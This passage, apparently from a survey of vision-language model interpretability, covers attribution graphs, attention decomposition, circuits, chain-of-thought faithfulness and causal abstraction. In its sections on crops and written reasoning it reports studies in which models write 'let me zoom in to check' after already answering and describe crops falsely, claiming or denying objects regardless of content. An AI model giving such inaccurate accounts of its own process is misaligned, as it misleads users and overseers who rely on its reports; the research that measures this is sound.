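The activation of the source is $a_s$, and $d_s$ is the vector it adds to the hidden state. The matrix $J$ describes how the frozen network carries that vector to the target, and $e_t$ is the direction the target responds to.
5. Prune the graph. Yang and colleagues keep adding the most influential nodes and edges until they reach 80% of the total influence for nodes and 98% for edges. This usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features.
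6. Name the remaining features by hand, merge those that seem to do the same thing, and add up the edges between the merged groups.

Suppose a feature for the look of a table has an activation of 4 at the table's token. If its weight on a "say table" feature at the final position is 0.5, the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A kitchen feature might add 1.5 and an error node 0.5, which gives the "say table" feature a total input of 4. Apart from constant terms, a feature's incoming edges always add up to its input.

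This is more informative than a heat map because it includes the intermediate steps. But like attribution scores, the edges into a feature don't show how its inputs combine. Suppose a refrigerator feature and a table feature each contribute 2 to a third feature. If the third feature activates only above 3, it needs both inputs, and if it activates above 1, either is enough. The edges are 2 and 2 in both cases, so a researcher has to check the threshold or remove one of the inputs to distinguish the cases.

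The error nodes leave another gap because they have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain where their contents came from. Including them makes the graph reproduce the original model's output exactly, but if they are removed, the errors build up from layer to layer. Without error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' largest set of transcoders for an 18-layer text model gave the same next token as the original in only half of cases, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. They also point out that a graph can match the output on one input and still describe a different mechanism. To test for this, they changed features in the original model and found that the effects mostly agreed with the graph.

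### Why the model attends to the table

For the kitchen question, freezing attention may be a bigger problem than the errors. If an attention head gives the table's token 0.8 of its attention, the graph treats 0.8 as a fixed number. One model might attend to the table because it stands to the right of the refrigerator, and another because it is the most prominent piece of furniture. The graphs for both models could show the same strong edge from the table to "say table". Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs account for the information moved between tokens, "but not why the model moved that information".

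Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, say that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts. Their solution is to break down the attention score itself. Before the softmax, the score is a product of the vectors at the two positions, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\Bigl(\sum_i a_i u_i\Bigr)^{\top} W_{QK} \Bigl(\sum_j b_j v_j\Bigr) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

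The features $u_i$, with activations $a_i$, are at the position that attends, and the features $v_j$, with activations $b_j$, are at the position that receives the attention. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The full version also has terms for biases and errors.

In one example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that "B" moved from the option to the answer. The new method showed that the heads attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active there. The researchers tested this by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to the wrong options. For the kitchen question, a comparable finding would be that a head attends to the table because a feature for the table's position matches a feature derived from "to the right of".

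The method explains attention scores rather than the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues still have to search by hand for reasons a head did not attend elsewhere. They also replace the transcoders with sparse autoencoders to make the calculation manageable, so effects that pass through feedforward layers are no longer linear.

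This line of work does not yet appear to extend to vision-language models. Kamath and colleagues' examples are all text. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks down queries and keys in language models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a version of GPT-2 with much sparser attention, but still freezes attention when it builds the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that generate images from text, but it also freezes attention. For vision-language models, targeted experiments such as exchanging position IDs provide better evidence about why attention goes to a particular region.

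### A drawn sum

Yang and colleagues traced how a model processed an image of an unfinished sum, 1 + 2. In the lower layers, the image activated features for numerals, including one for numbers from 0 to 5. Higher layers had several visual features for three, including one that responded to groups of three objects and another that responded to charts, roughly where the axis reached 3. The middle and upper layers also contained features for mathematical operations.

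Yang and colleagues conclude that the model seems to do part of the sum with visual features, but elsewhere they suggest that the features for mathematical operations do the addition in a form closer to language. The graph cannot show which is right. A feature for three may be a step in the calculation, or it may represent a result the model has already worked out somewhere else. It would also be active if the model had memorised that 1 and 2 make 3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to separate features that "mediate the computation" from those that represent its output.

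The names given to features are also uncertain. Features active on text are fairly easy to name from the surrounding words, but visual tokens have no words attached. Yang and colleagues therefore judged what each token represented using the vision encoder's attention maps, which are the kind of heat map this method is supposed to go beyond. They report that these maps sometimes fail to pick out the relevant region.

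People also decide which features belong together, so a different person might draw a different graph. Finding the strongest examples for about 1,000 features takes 20 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, so it is hard to check the conclusions on more than a few images.

### Six fingers

Another graph traces the model's response to a picture of a hand with six fingers. Given the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered "5" and scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. Yang and colleagues found a path from the image to features for five and then to the answer, apparently driven by a visual feature that combines a hand with the number five. They found no feature for six, or for six objects.

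Unlike the heat map of the five-ringed Audi logo, the graph supports one explanation over others: the model recognised a hand and recalled the usual number of fingers instead of counting them.

The missing feature for six is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that the vision encoder did not represent the sixth finger properly, but they allow that the model may have ignored it. Their graph is poor evidence for either explanation, because pruning removes features with little influence on the answer. A feature for six that the model ignored would probably have been removed. The transcoder may also never have learned a feature for six, in which case the information would be in an error node. A model can have such information and still answer "four", as with Vo and colleagues' five-legged animals.

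### From Mars to Earth

Yang and colleagues also changed features to test whether they had the expected effects. They gave the model pictures of Mars and Earth with the prompt "This is the planet" and made a graph for each. In the Mars run, they switched off the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and set the features they had found for Earth to chosen values. Later features and the final answer then became related to Earth.

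The swap shows that these features carry the planet's identity and that later steps depend on it. As in the binding experiments, general damage is unlikely to explain such a specific change. But Yang and colleagues ran the swap on the version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its feedforward layers, so it is direct evidence about that version rather than the original model. They also judged the results by inspection.

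The task also requires little beyond recognition. In the kitchen, the equivalent swap would replace the table's features with a chair's, and the answer would presumably become "chair". That would confirm where the name comes from, but not how the model found the object on the right. The Mars graph also contained features for rockets and space shuttles, which were not in the picture, so an active feature with a clear name need not correspond to anything in the image. Yang and colleagues regard these features as associations that planets activate.

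### Comparing transcoders with sparse autoencoders

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders on Gemma-3-4B. The transcoders left 4.9% of the variance in their targets unexplained, about the same as the autoencoders' 4.8%. To compare the two methods, the researchers used each one's features to score image patches for a word in a caption, then removed the ten highest-scoring patches.

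In the examples Damianos and colleagues show, removing the transcoder's patches lowered the word's probability more, and those patches were more often on the object the word described. These are individual pictures rather than an average over many captions, so it is unclear how general the advantage is, and the comparison tests only localisation.

As a control, Damianos and colleagues paired photographs with questions that need no image, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the transcoder's top patches had almost no effect. They take this as evidence that transcoders do not assign importance to images indiscriminately, but if the model does not need the photograph, removing any ten patches should have little effect, even ones chosen by a bad method. The graphs for these questions are better evidence, because they contained very few connections from the image to the answer.

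Damianos and colleagues also tested whether they could detect hallucinations from the shape of a graph. They used 150 answers to questions from HaloQuest, a dataset designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. From each graph they calculated five numbers, including how far apart its tokens were in the sequence and how evenly activation was spread over its features. A simple classifier based on these numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one about 68% of the time.

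That is a weak signal, since the random baseline scored 0.55 instead of the expected 0.50, which suggests that results on a sample of this size are noisy. The averages for the two groups were also close. The mean distance between tokens, for example, was 64.5 for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones, and differences in prompt length might partly explain that gap. Even a reliable classifier of this kind could only flag an answer as suspicious, because the shape of a graph does not show which step went wrong.

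The features were rarely specific. Across 10,000 captioned photographs, only four of 40,960 features were active for just one token, while 45 were active for all 2,413 tokens in the captions. About half were active for between 21 and 100 tokens. A feature can be active for several tokens and still have one meaning, since a feature for dogs should respond to "dog", "puppy" and "terrier". But a feature that is active for every token cannot have a useful name, and an edge from it explains little.

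### The same task in pictures and text

Researchers can also look for a circuit, a set of model parts that together perform a task, without translating it into named features. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) the same five tasks as pictures and as text. In the counting task, for example, a model counted bananas in either a picture of objects or a list of words. The other tasks were arithmetic, naming the colour of an object at a given position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene.

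For each task, the researchers scored attention heads and feedforward neurons by how much the answer would change if they replaced that part's activation with its activation from a different prompt. Testing each replacement separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They then kept the smallest set of top-scoring parts that preserved over 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activations of everything else.

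Estimates from gradients can be wrong. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared similar estimates with real patching in two models that control robots and found close agreement in only one. Nikankin and colleagues' final check uses real replacements, so it shows that their circuits are sufficient even if some individual scores are inaccurate. It does not show that every part of each circuit is necessary.

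They divided each circuit according to where in the prompt it operates, compared the picture and text versions, and then exchanged one part at a time between them:

| Part of the prompt | Overlap between picture and text | Effect of exchanging the parts |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or the text describing it | Almost none | As bad as using random parts |
| The question | 12% | Small |
| The final position | 38% | Small |

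The overlaps are corrected for chance. The models therefore process the question and produce the answer with mostly different components, but these components can replace each other. The main difference is in how the models process the picture.

If this result is general, findings about how models answer questions about text may help explain how they answer questions about images, once the visual information is in a suitable form. But being able to exchange two circuits shows only that they do equivalent work, not whether either one counts the bananas or estimates their number from a general impression.

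Nikankin and colleagues found that visual tokens become more similar to the matching text in later layers, after the question tokens have already taken information from them. To test whether this similarity comes too late to help, they copied the visual tokens' later states back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The gains varied widely. Pixtral's accuracy at judging mood rose by 17.8 points, about a quarter of the total gain over all 15 combinations of model and task, while Qwen's accuracy at recalling facts rose by only 0.3.

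The extra processing might have helped for a reason other than making the visual tokens more like text. To check, the researchers did the same with text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. But the models were already more accurate on text, so they had less room to improve.

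## Reasons and steps that the model writes out

Tracing features and circuits takes a lot of work even for one picture, while asking the model for its reasons takes seconds. The reply can also include what a heat map leaves out, such as the relation between two regions in "Table, because it is to the right of the refrigerator." But this explanation is just another output of the model, which may have reached its answer in some other way.

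### From justifications to crops

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) combined written reasons with localisation in *Multimodal Explanations*. They collected reasons that people wrote for answers to questions about photographs (the VQA-X dataset) and for labels of what people in photographs are doing (ACT-X). Their model chose an answer, then wrote a justification and produced an attention map of the evidence. It learned to write justifications by imitating the human ones. The people who wrote the human justifications did not know how the model reached its answers, so even a perfect imitation could misdescribe the model.

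Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some also write the coordinates of boxes in the image as they reason. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced "thinking with images" with o3 and o4-mini, which crop, zoom and rotate the picture while they reason (Shao, Yang and colleagues, *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, 2026). Open models such as DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Qwen3-VL can do this too. To zoom in, the model writes a request with the coordinates of a region, a program returns an enlarged crop, and the crop is added to the sequence as new visual tokens.

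A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Steps written before the answer can influence it because later tokens attend to them, but the answer may not depend on them.

### Plausible, well placed or faithful

A written reason is plausible if it convinces a person, well placed if it names the region that contains the evidence, and faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A reason can have some of these properties without the others. The earlier model, for example, names the most prominent furniture near the refrigerator, whichever side it is on. If it writes that the table is to the right of the refrigerator, the reason is plausible and well placed but not faithful. Writing that the table was the biggest thing nearby would be faithful, but nobody would accept that as a good reason for the answer.

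Researchers do not always use the word "faithful" in this sense. *CodeV* (2025) tests whether a model's crops contain the object in the question and whether its answer is correct. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) tests whether the steps that describe the image are accurate, and reports only a weak link between accurate steps and correct answers. Both checks are useful, but a crop can contain the right object, and a step can be accurate, without affecting the answer.

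### Comparing the inputs behind an answer and its explanation

CC-SHAP is a measure of whether a model's answer and its explanation depend on the same parts of the input. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, applied it to vision-language models. They begin by calculating a Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ for every input token $j$ and every token $t$ that the model writes. Since some output tokens have much larger values than others, they turn the values into shares and average these over the $T$ output tokens:

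$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t$$

They do this once for the answer and once for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists, $c^A$ and $c^E$:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{c^A \cdot c^E}{\lVert c^A\rVert\,\lVert c^E\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the inputs' contributions to the answer and to the explanation are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. Suppose the kitchen question had only three inputs: the refrigerator, the table and the word "right". If their contributions were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the answer and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the explanation, the score would be about 0.65.

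Parcalabescu and Frank tested four 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023 and 2024. On multiple-choice tests of image captions, the three models based on LLaVA often had negative scores, while the newest model, mPLUG-Owl3, had positive ones. On open questions, two of the three LLaVA-based models also had positive scores, so the result depends heavily on the task's format. The calculation takes a lot of computing, so they used only 100 examples from each dataset and divided most images into 36 patches.

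Parcalabescu and Frank also compared the total contributions of image and text. On open questions from VQA, a standard dataset, the text accounted for 85–97% of the contributions to the answer. Its share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models explained themselves, and the drop was larger for chain-of-thought than for explanations written afterwards. They ask why a model that hardly needed the image to answer would rely on it more to explain. The model may be inventing a visual reason for a guess. But an explanation, unlike a one-word answer, usually has to describe the image, so we should expect some difference even if the explanation is faithful.

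A high CC-SHAP score can also mislead. If the same-colour model from earlier explained its answer by the objects' positions, the answer and the explanation could still depend equally on the same two regions. CC-SHAP would then be close to 1 even though the explanation was false. It compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, so it cannot detect a false description of how the model used those parts.

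### Training a model to look at what it mentions

Instead of only measuring agreement between a model's reasoning and the relevant regions, researchers can train for it. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, reward a model for drawing on the right part of the image while it reasons. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each visual token adds directly to the logit of a word the model writes. This is the sum, over all layers and heads, of the token's attention weight times what its value vector contributes to that logit.
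2. To trace the image's influence on the answer by way of the written reasoning, multiply the attention from the reasoning to the image by the attention from the answer to the reasoning. Use the product in place of the attention weights in step 1.
3. Calculate what share of the resulting map lies inside a box that people drew around the evidence.
4. Use this share as a reward in reinforcement learning, along with rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

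Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,080 questions raised the share of the map inside the box from 19.3% to 30.1%. The highest point of the map lay in the box for 24.5% of questions before training and 38.6% after. A model trained without the saliency reward reached 25.3% and 32.6%, so more than half of each gain came from the rest of the training. The reward also raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points.

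The target in Saliency-R1 is a box drawn by a human, so the saliency reward does not depend on what the model writes about the boxed region in its reasoning. A model that wrote "the table is to the left of the refrigerator" could get the full saliency reward if its saliency map covered the box.

Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, take the target from the model's own words. Their method, called Self-Saliency or self-grounded attention, splits the reasoning into steps and keeps those that describe the image. Another model, Grounding-DINO, draws boxes around the objects each step mentions. If $u$ is the set of patches in those boxes and $a(p)$ is the attention that patch $p$ receives while the model writes the step, the score is

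$$\frac{\frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{p\in u} a(p)}{\max_p a(p)}$$

Berger and colleagues take the attention from two heads in layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B, which they chose because the heads' scores correlated best with accuracy. After training, the model averaged 64.3 on 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for the same training without this reward and 61.1 for the original model. But on HallusionBench, a test of hallucinations and visual illusions, it scored 55.7, down from the original model's 63.2.

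The model could raise its score either by attending to what it wrote about or by writing about what it already attended to. To find out which it did, Berger and colleagues had the model process the same fixed texts before and after this stage of training. Both before and after training, the two rewarded heads gave 46.2% of their visual attention to the regions mentioned in the texts. Across all the heads in the layer, the share rose slightly, from 61.2% to 62.1%. The training therefore mainly changed the model's own written reasoning, which became about a third shorter and referred to larger regions.

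That could still be an improvement, since a reason that refers to what the model attends to may be closer to the truth than one that doesn't. But the earlier experiments on attention sinks showed that attention is a poor measure of what a model used. Even if the boxes in a step matched the model's attention perfectly, that would establish little about relations, since changing "right" to "left" in the step should leave its boxes nearly the same.

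### Removing an object and checking the explanation

A more direct test is to change the image and check whether the explanation mentions what mattered. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this by using an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack. The shift in the answer is half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities:

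$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

Another model checks whether the explanation for either the original photograph or the edited version mentions the object. The score is the correlation between the shift and these mentions across all image pairs. It is high if a model mentions objects mainly when removing them causes a large shift.

Across eight open models, the correlations were positive but weak, and they were higher when the model explained its answer afterwards than when it reasoned first:

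| Dataset | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| SNLI-VE (whether an image supports a statement) | 0.264 | 0.129 |

This is surprising, because only reasoning written first can affect the answer. Part of the difference may come from noise. As a control, the editor reproduced 500 photographs without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned first, reproducing the image shifted the probabilities by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.138 when an object was removed. When it answered first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096. A model that reasons first may write something different after even a trivial change to the image, and the new wording can change the answer. These shifts are unrelated to the missing object, so they would lower the correlation even if both kinds of explanation were equally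 faithful.

A simpler score counts a failure only if removing an object changes the top answer and no explanation mentions that object. Every model scored between 0.86 and 0.96, but the score is of little use because removing one object rarely changed the top answer.

The test also counts an explanation as a success if it mentions the refrigerator, whether it describes the refrigerator's colour, its position or something irrelevant. In a smaller experiment that changed an object's colour instead of removing the object, the explanation still had to mention only the object, not its colour.

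### Changing a written step or a crop

When a model crops the image as it reasons, researchers can alter either its written steps or its crops before it answers. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, did this with DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, two models that learned to crop through reinforcement learning. They either had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the written steps or replaced the crops with regions that barely overlapped the originals. On V\*Bench's questions about small objects, the mistakes lowered accuracy by 13.1 points for DeepEyes and 8.2 for Pixel Reasoner. The replacement crops lowered it by 1.1 and 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

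The answers therefore depended much more on the words than on the crops. But the two changes are not equally severe, because a mistake in the text can point directly to a wrong answer, while a model given a wrong crop still has the whole photograph.

Liu and colleagues then trained a model with a reward for small crops that were enough to answer the question. In their test, GPT-4o could answer correctly from the new model's crops alone in 76% of cases, compared with 41% for crops from Pixel Reasoner. Yet the new model's own answers still didn't depend much on the crops. Wrong crops lowered its accuracy by only 3.7 points, while mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8 points.

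### Models that ignore their crops and models that don't

Newer models can behave differently. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by replacing every crop they requested with a random part of the same photograph. The table shows their accuracy on V\*Bench.

| Model | No crops | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
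| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes seems to gain nothing from its crops. The last three models evidently do respond to theirs, since they performed far worse with random crops than with none. They often wrote that the crop did not match the request, then kept requesting more. Mini-o3 reached the limit on the number of crops in 85% of cases, often without giving an answer. When Wang and colleagues forced such models to answer, accuracy was still well below normal.

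They also measured how each crop changed the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one, then repeated the measurement with an irrelevant crop in its place. For DeepEyes, a requested crop raised this difference by 0.41 on average and an irrelevant one by 0.36, so most of the change came from making the request rather than from what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.20 and 0.00.

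Even with Qwen3-VL-8B, cropping made little difference in 71% of runs, because either the model was already almost certain of the correct option before the first crop or no crop helped noticeably. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all of the gain in accuracy from cropping came from the 21% of runs in which a crop helped and the model stopped at a sensible point. This is partly true by definition, because they defined that group partly by whether a crop made the correct option more likely. The group's small size is more informative. In about 58% of the runs where crops made no difference, the models had written their final answer before requesting a crop, so a line such as "let me zoom in to check" did not describe a real check.

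### False claims about a crop

A model that ignores a crop may also describe it wrongly. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's first crop with one that did or did not contain the object in question, and read what the model wrote next.

| Model | Denied an object that was there | Claimed an object that was not there |
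|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes claimed to see the object almost every time, so its statement contains no information about the crop. CodeV almost always denied seeing it, even though its developers had rewarded it for cropping the right region. CodeV would score well if judged by a heat map or a check of the boxes.

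Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training to see how this developed. During training, the model's accuracy without crops rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of false claims about crops that missed the object rose from 51.7% to 100%. The researchers suspect that as the model improved, it could answer more of the training questions from the whole photograph, so it got the same reward whether or not it read the crop.

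Their own model, FaithTwI, trains on questions that it currently answers better with the correct crop. If $I$ is the photograph, $q$ the question and $V^+$ the correct crop, a question qualifies if

$$\text{acc}(I, V^+, q) - \text{acc}(I, q) \ge \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a minimum gain in accuracy. Because the model keeps improving, the selection changes during training. FaithTwI recognised whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time, and it scored 90.1% on V\*Bench, up from 78.5% for the model it was built on. This fits the researchers' explanation but does not isolate it. Their training data also included photographs with the evidence hidden, for which the model had to state that the question was unanswerable. That may have directly taught it to admit when it could not see something.

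FaithTwI's statements describe the crop much more reliably, but they may still not reliably describe how the model got its answer. A model can correctly report that a crop contains a table and then base its answer on something else.

### Leaving the crops out altogether

Shao and colleagues went further and trained a model that never receives its crops. It writes reasoning and coordinates as usual, but a fixed notice that the image was skipped replaces each crop, both in training and in use. In one example, the model requests a crop of a motorcyclist, does not receive it, and then writes that the helmet "appears white". This is correct and could come from the original photograph, which the model still has.

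With 65,000 training examples, this model averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for a model that received the crops. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of cropping is the text the model writes when it requests a crop, describing where to look and what to look for. Consistent with this, removing the reasoning from a smaller set of training examples lowered average accuracy by 11.3 points, and removing the coordinates lowered it by 6.8.

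But neither version was better than the original model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which averages 73.9% on the same benchmarks when it answers directly, according to Shao and colleagues. The experiment shows that the crops were unnecessary in this setting, where cropping did not improve on direct answers. It is therefore weaker evidence about Qwen3-VL or Mini-o3, whose accuracy did rise with crops.

A separate test by Shao and colleagues provides a better argument. Gemini 3 Flash answered 51.2% of 1,000 questions correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the image, and 73.1% when the image was replaced with the text and coordinates another model had written before its first crop. That text therefore contained much of the information needed for the answer. It could also contain the answer itself, since models often reach one before they crop.

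### Steps that a program carries out

Another approach is to build a system whose written steps are the computation. This comes closer to the interpretable models Rudin recommends. *Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) turns a question into a layout of small neural networks, called modules. One module finds an object, another moves attention to a related place, and another describes what is there. For the kitchen question, the layout could look much like the program GQA supplies, except that the system runs it. Each module receives the previous module's output, so if "find refrigerator" returns the wrong region, the next step starts from that region.

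Visual programs use ready-made models in place of modules trained together. In *Visual Programming* (2023), Gupta and Kembhavi had GPT-3 write a short program for each question from a few examples. A program for the kitchen question might be:

find the refrigerator → crop the area to its right → ask a question-answering model what furniture is in the crop

The system handles "to the right of" with an ordinary rule that keeps the pixels on one side of a box. A reader doesn't have to search attention heads for the relation, and can predict which area the program would crop if the refrigerator and the table swapped places.

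The explanation doesn't cover what happens inside each module. The question-answering model may name the table because it recognises one or because kitchens usually have tables. If the program calls a detector to find a "white refrigerator", the user can't tell whether the detector checked the colour. A program whose only step is to pass the whole question to a vision-language model faithfully describes what the system did but explains almost nothing about how the model reached its answer.

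Even the name of a module can be misleading. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) found that modules' intermediate outputs often differed from what their names implied. When modules are trained together only to produce correct answers, one module can end up performing part of another's function, as when "find" does some of the filtering intended for "filter". Training the modules on correct intermediate results, which someone has to supply, made them much more faithful with little loss of accuracy.

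Programs can lose accuracy in other ways. If a question takes four steps and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 81% of the time. A program also can't use a clue that its steps leave out, such as the chairs around a partly hidden table. But breaking up a question can help a weak model. Gupta and Kembhavi's system scored 2.7 points higher on GQA than the question-answering model it used as a component, though today's vision-language models are much stronger than the components available at the time.

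Some current systems combine the two approaches. Thyme and CodeV write code that crops or otherwise processes the image, and a computer runs it and returns the result to the model. Running the code guarantees that the crop matches the written coordinates, but not that the model uses the crop. Thyme, for instance, did almost as well with random crops. It still has the whole photograph and can answer from that, whereas each step of a visual program works from the previous step's output.

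## What shows that the use of a region has been explained

Anyone can read a visual program's code to see how its steps fit together. With an ordinary vision-language model, a researcher has to propose an account of how the model used a region and then test that account, and some tests are much easier to pass than others.

### Tests from weak to strong

Suppose the proposed account of the kitchen question is that the model finds the white refrigerator, selects the place to its right and names the object there. A full explanation should pass all of these tests, which start with the weakest:

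1. The account predicts which regions matter. Covering the refrigerator or the table should make "table" less likely, while covering the sink should make little difference.
2. It predicts the answer after an edit on which rival accounts disagree. If the table trades places with a chair on the refrigerator's left, the answer should become "chair".
3. It predicts what happens when someone changes the proposed variable inside the model. Exchanging the internal places of the table and the chair should also produce "chair", although the photograph stays the same.
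4. It predicts the model's errors, including which wrong answer the model gives. If the model confuses the white refrigerator with a cream one, it should name the furniture beside the cream one.
5. It holds for scenes, wordings and models that played no part in developing it.

As the earlier heat maps showed, the first test rules out very little. The second needs no access to the model's internals, but unlike the third, it cannot separate two mechanisms that give the same answer to every photograph. An account may also do well on one test and poorly on another. The position-ID account did well when Assouel and colleagues swapped the keys, but explained only some of the errors on harder pictures.

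The third test requires a specific change in the answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small text model, that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the correct answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. That drop alone does not show that the 12 neurons held the name of the capital. When Yavuz gave them the values they had taken for other capitals, the margin hardly moved. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information specific to one capital, such as Paris.

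### Causal abstraction

The third test has a formal version called causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out its theory. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the model and matches each of its variables to some part of the network. The researcher then runs both on a base input, but sets one variable and the matching part of the network to the values they have on a source input. This change is called an interchange intervention, or activation patch. If the algorithm is right, both should then give the same answer.

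The "same colour" and "left of" rules from earlier make a good test case. The variables are the two objects' colours in the same-colour algorithm and their positions in the left-of algorithm. Number the places along the wall from 1 to 4 and take three photographs:

| Photograph | Refrigerator | Table | Same colour | Left of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | White, place 3 | White, place 4 | Yes | Yes |
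| Source 1 | Brown, place 3 | Brown, place 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Source 2 | White, place 1 | White, place 2 | Yes | Yes |

The photographs themselves cannot separate the rules, because each rule answers "yes" to all three. Interventions can:

| Change made during the run on the base photograph | Same colour | Left of |
|---|---|---|
| Table's colour taken from source 1 | No | Yes |
| Table's position taken from source 2 | Yes | No |

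In the first row, the same-colour algorithm compares a white refrigerator with a brown table. If the network answered "no", that would be strong evidence for this algorithm, because the network doesn't answer "no" for either photograph by itself.

A "yes" is harder to interpret, because the network may not compare colours, or the researcher may have patched a part that does not hold the table's colour. The variable may also be slightly wrong. Position IDs in the Qwen models, for example, are mostly relative to other objects. The table is to the right of the refrigerator in both the base and source 2, so a model with relative IDs might answer "yes" in the second row even if it does use the left-of rule.

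Researchers usually repeat such interventions on many pairs of inputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. This score depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. If a network follows the same-colour rule perfectly, but the two rules give different outputs on only 10% of the interventions, the left-of rule still scores 90%.

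A variable need not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers often have to search for it. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, does this as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions the variable may occupy.
2. Rotate the layer's hidden state with a learned matrix, so that the variable gets coordinates of its own.
3. Copy those coordinates from the source run into the base run, undo the rotation and let the network finish.
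4. Adjust the matrix until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.
5. Measure the accuracy on new pairs.

Most of the objections to causal abstraction concern step 4. The search optimises for the agreement that researchers then present as evidence.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every sub-network, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for each in the network. They found 159 ways to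 place an algorithm in the network with a perfect intervention score, including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations that fit them, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. A vision-language model is much larger and does far more tasks, so it is hard to guess from these results how many explanations would fit it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS normally allows only rotations. If it may use any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. Two of these assumptions are that the hidden state still contains everything about the input and that some hidden state produces each possible output. The function can therefore identify the input, compute the algorithm's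 answer itself and substitute a hidden state that produces that answer. On photographs where the two rules agree, a network that compares positions could then get a perfect score as one that compares colours.

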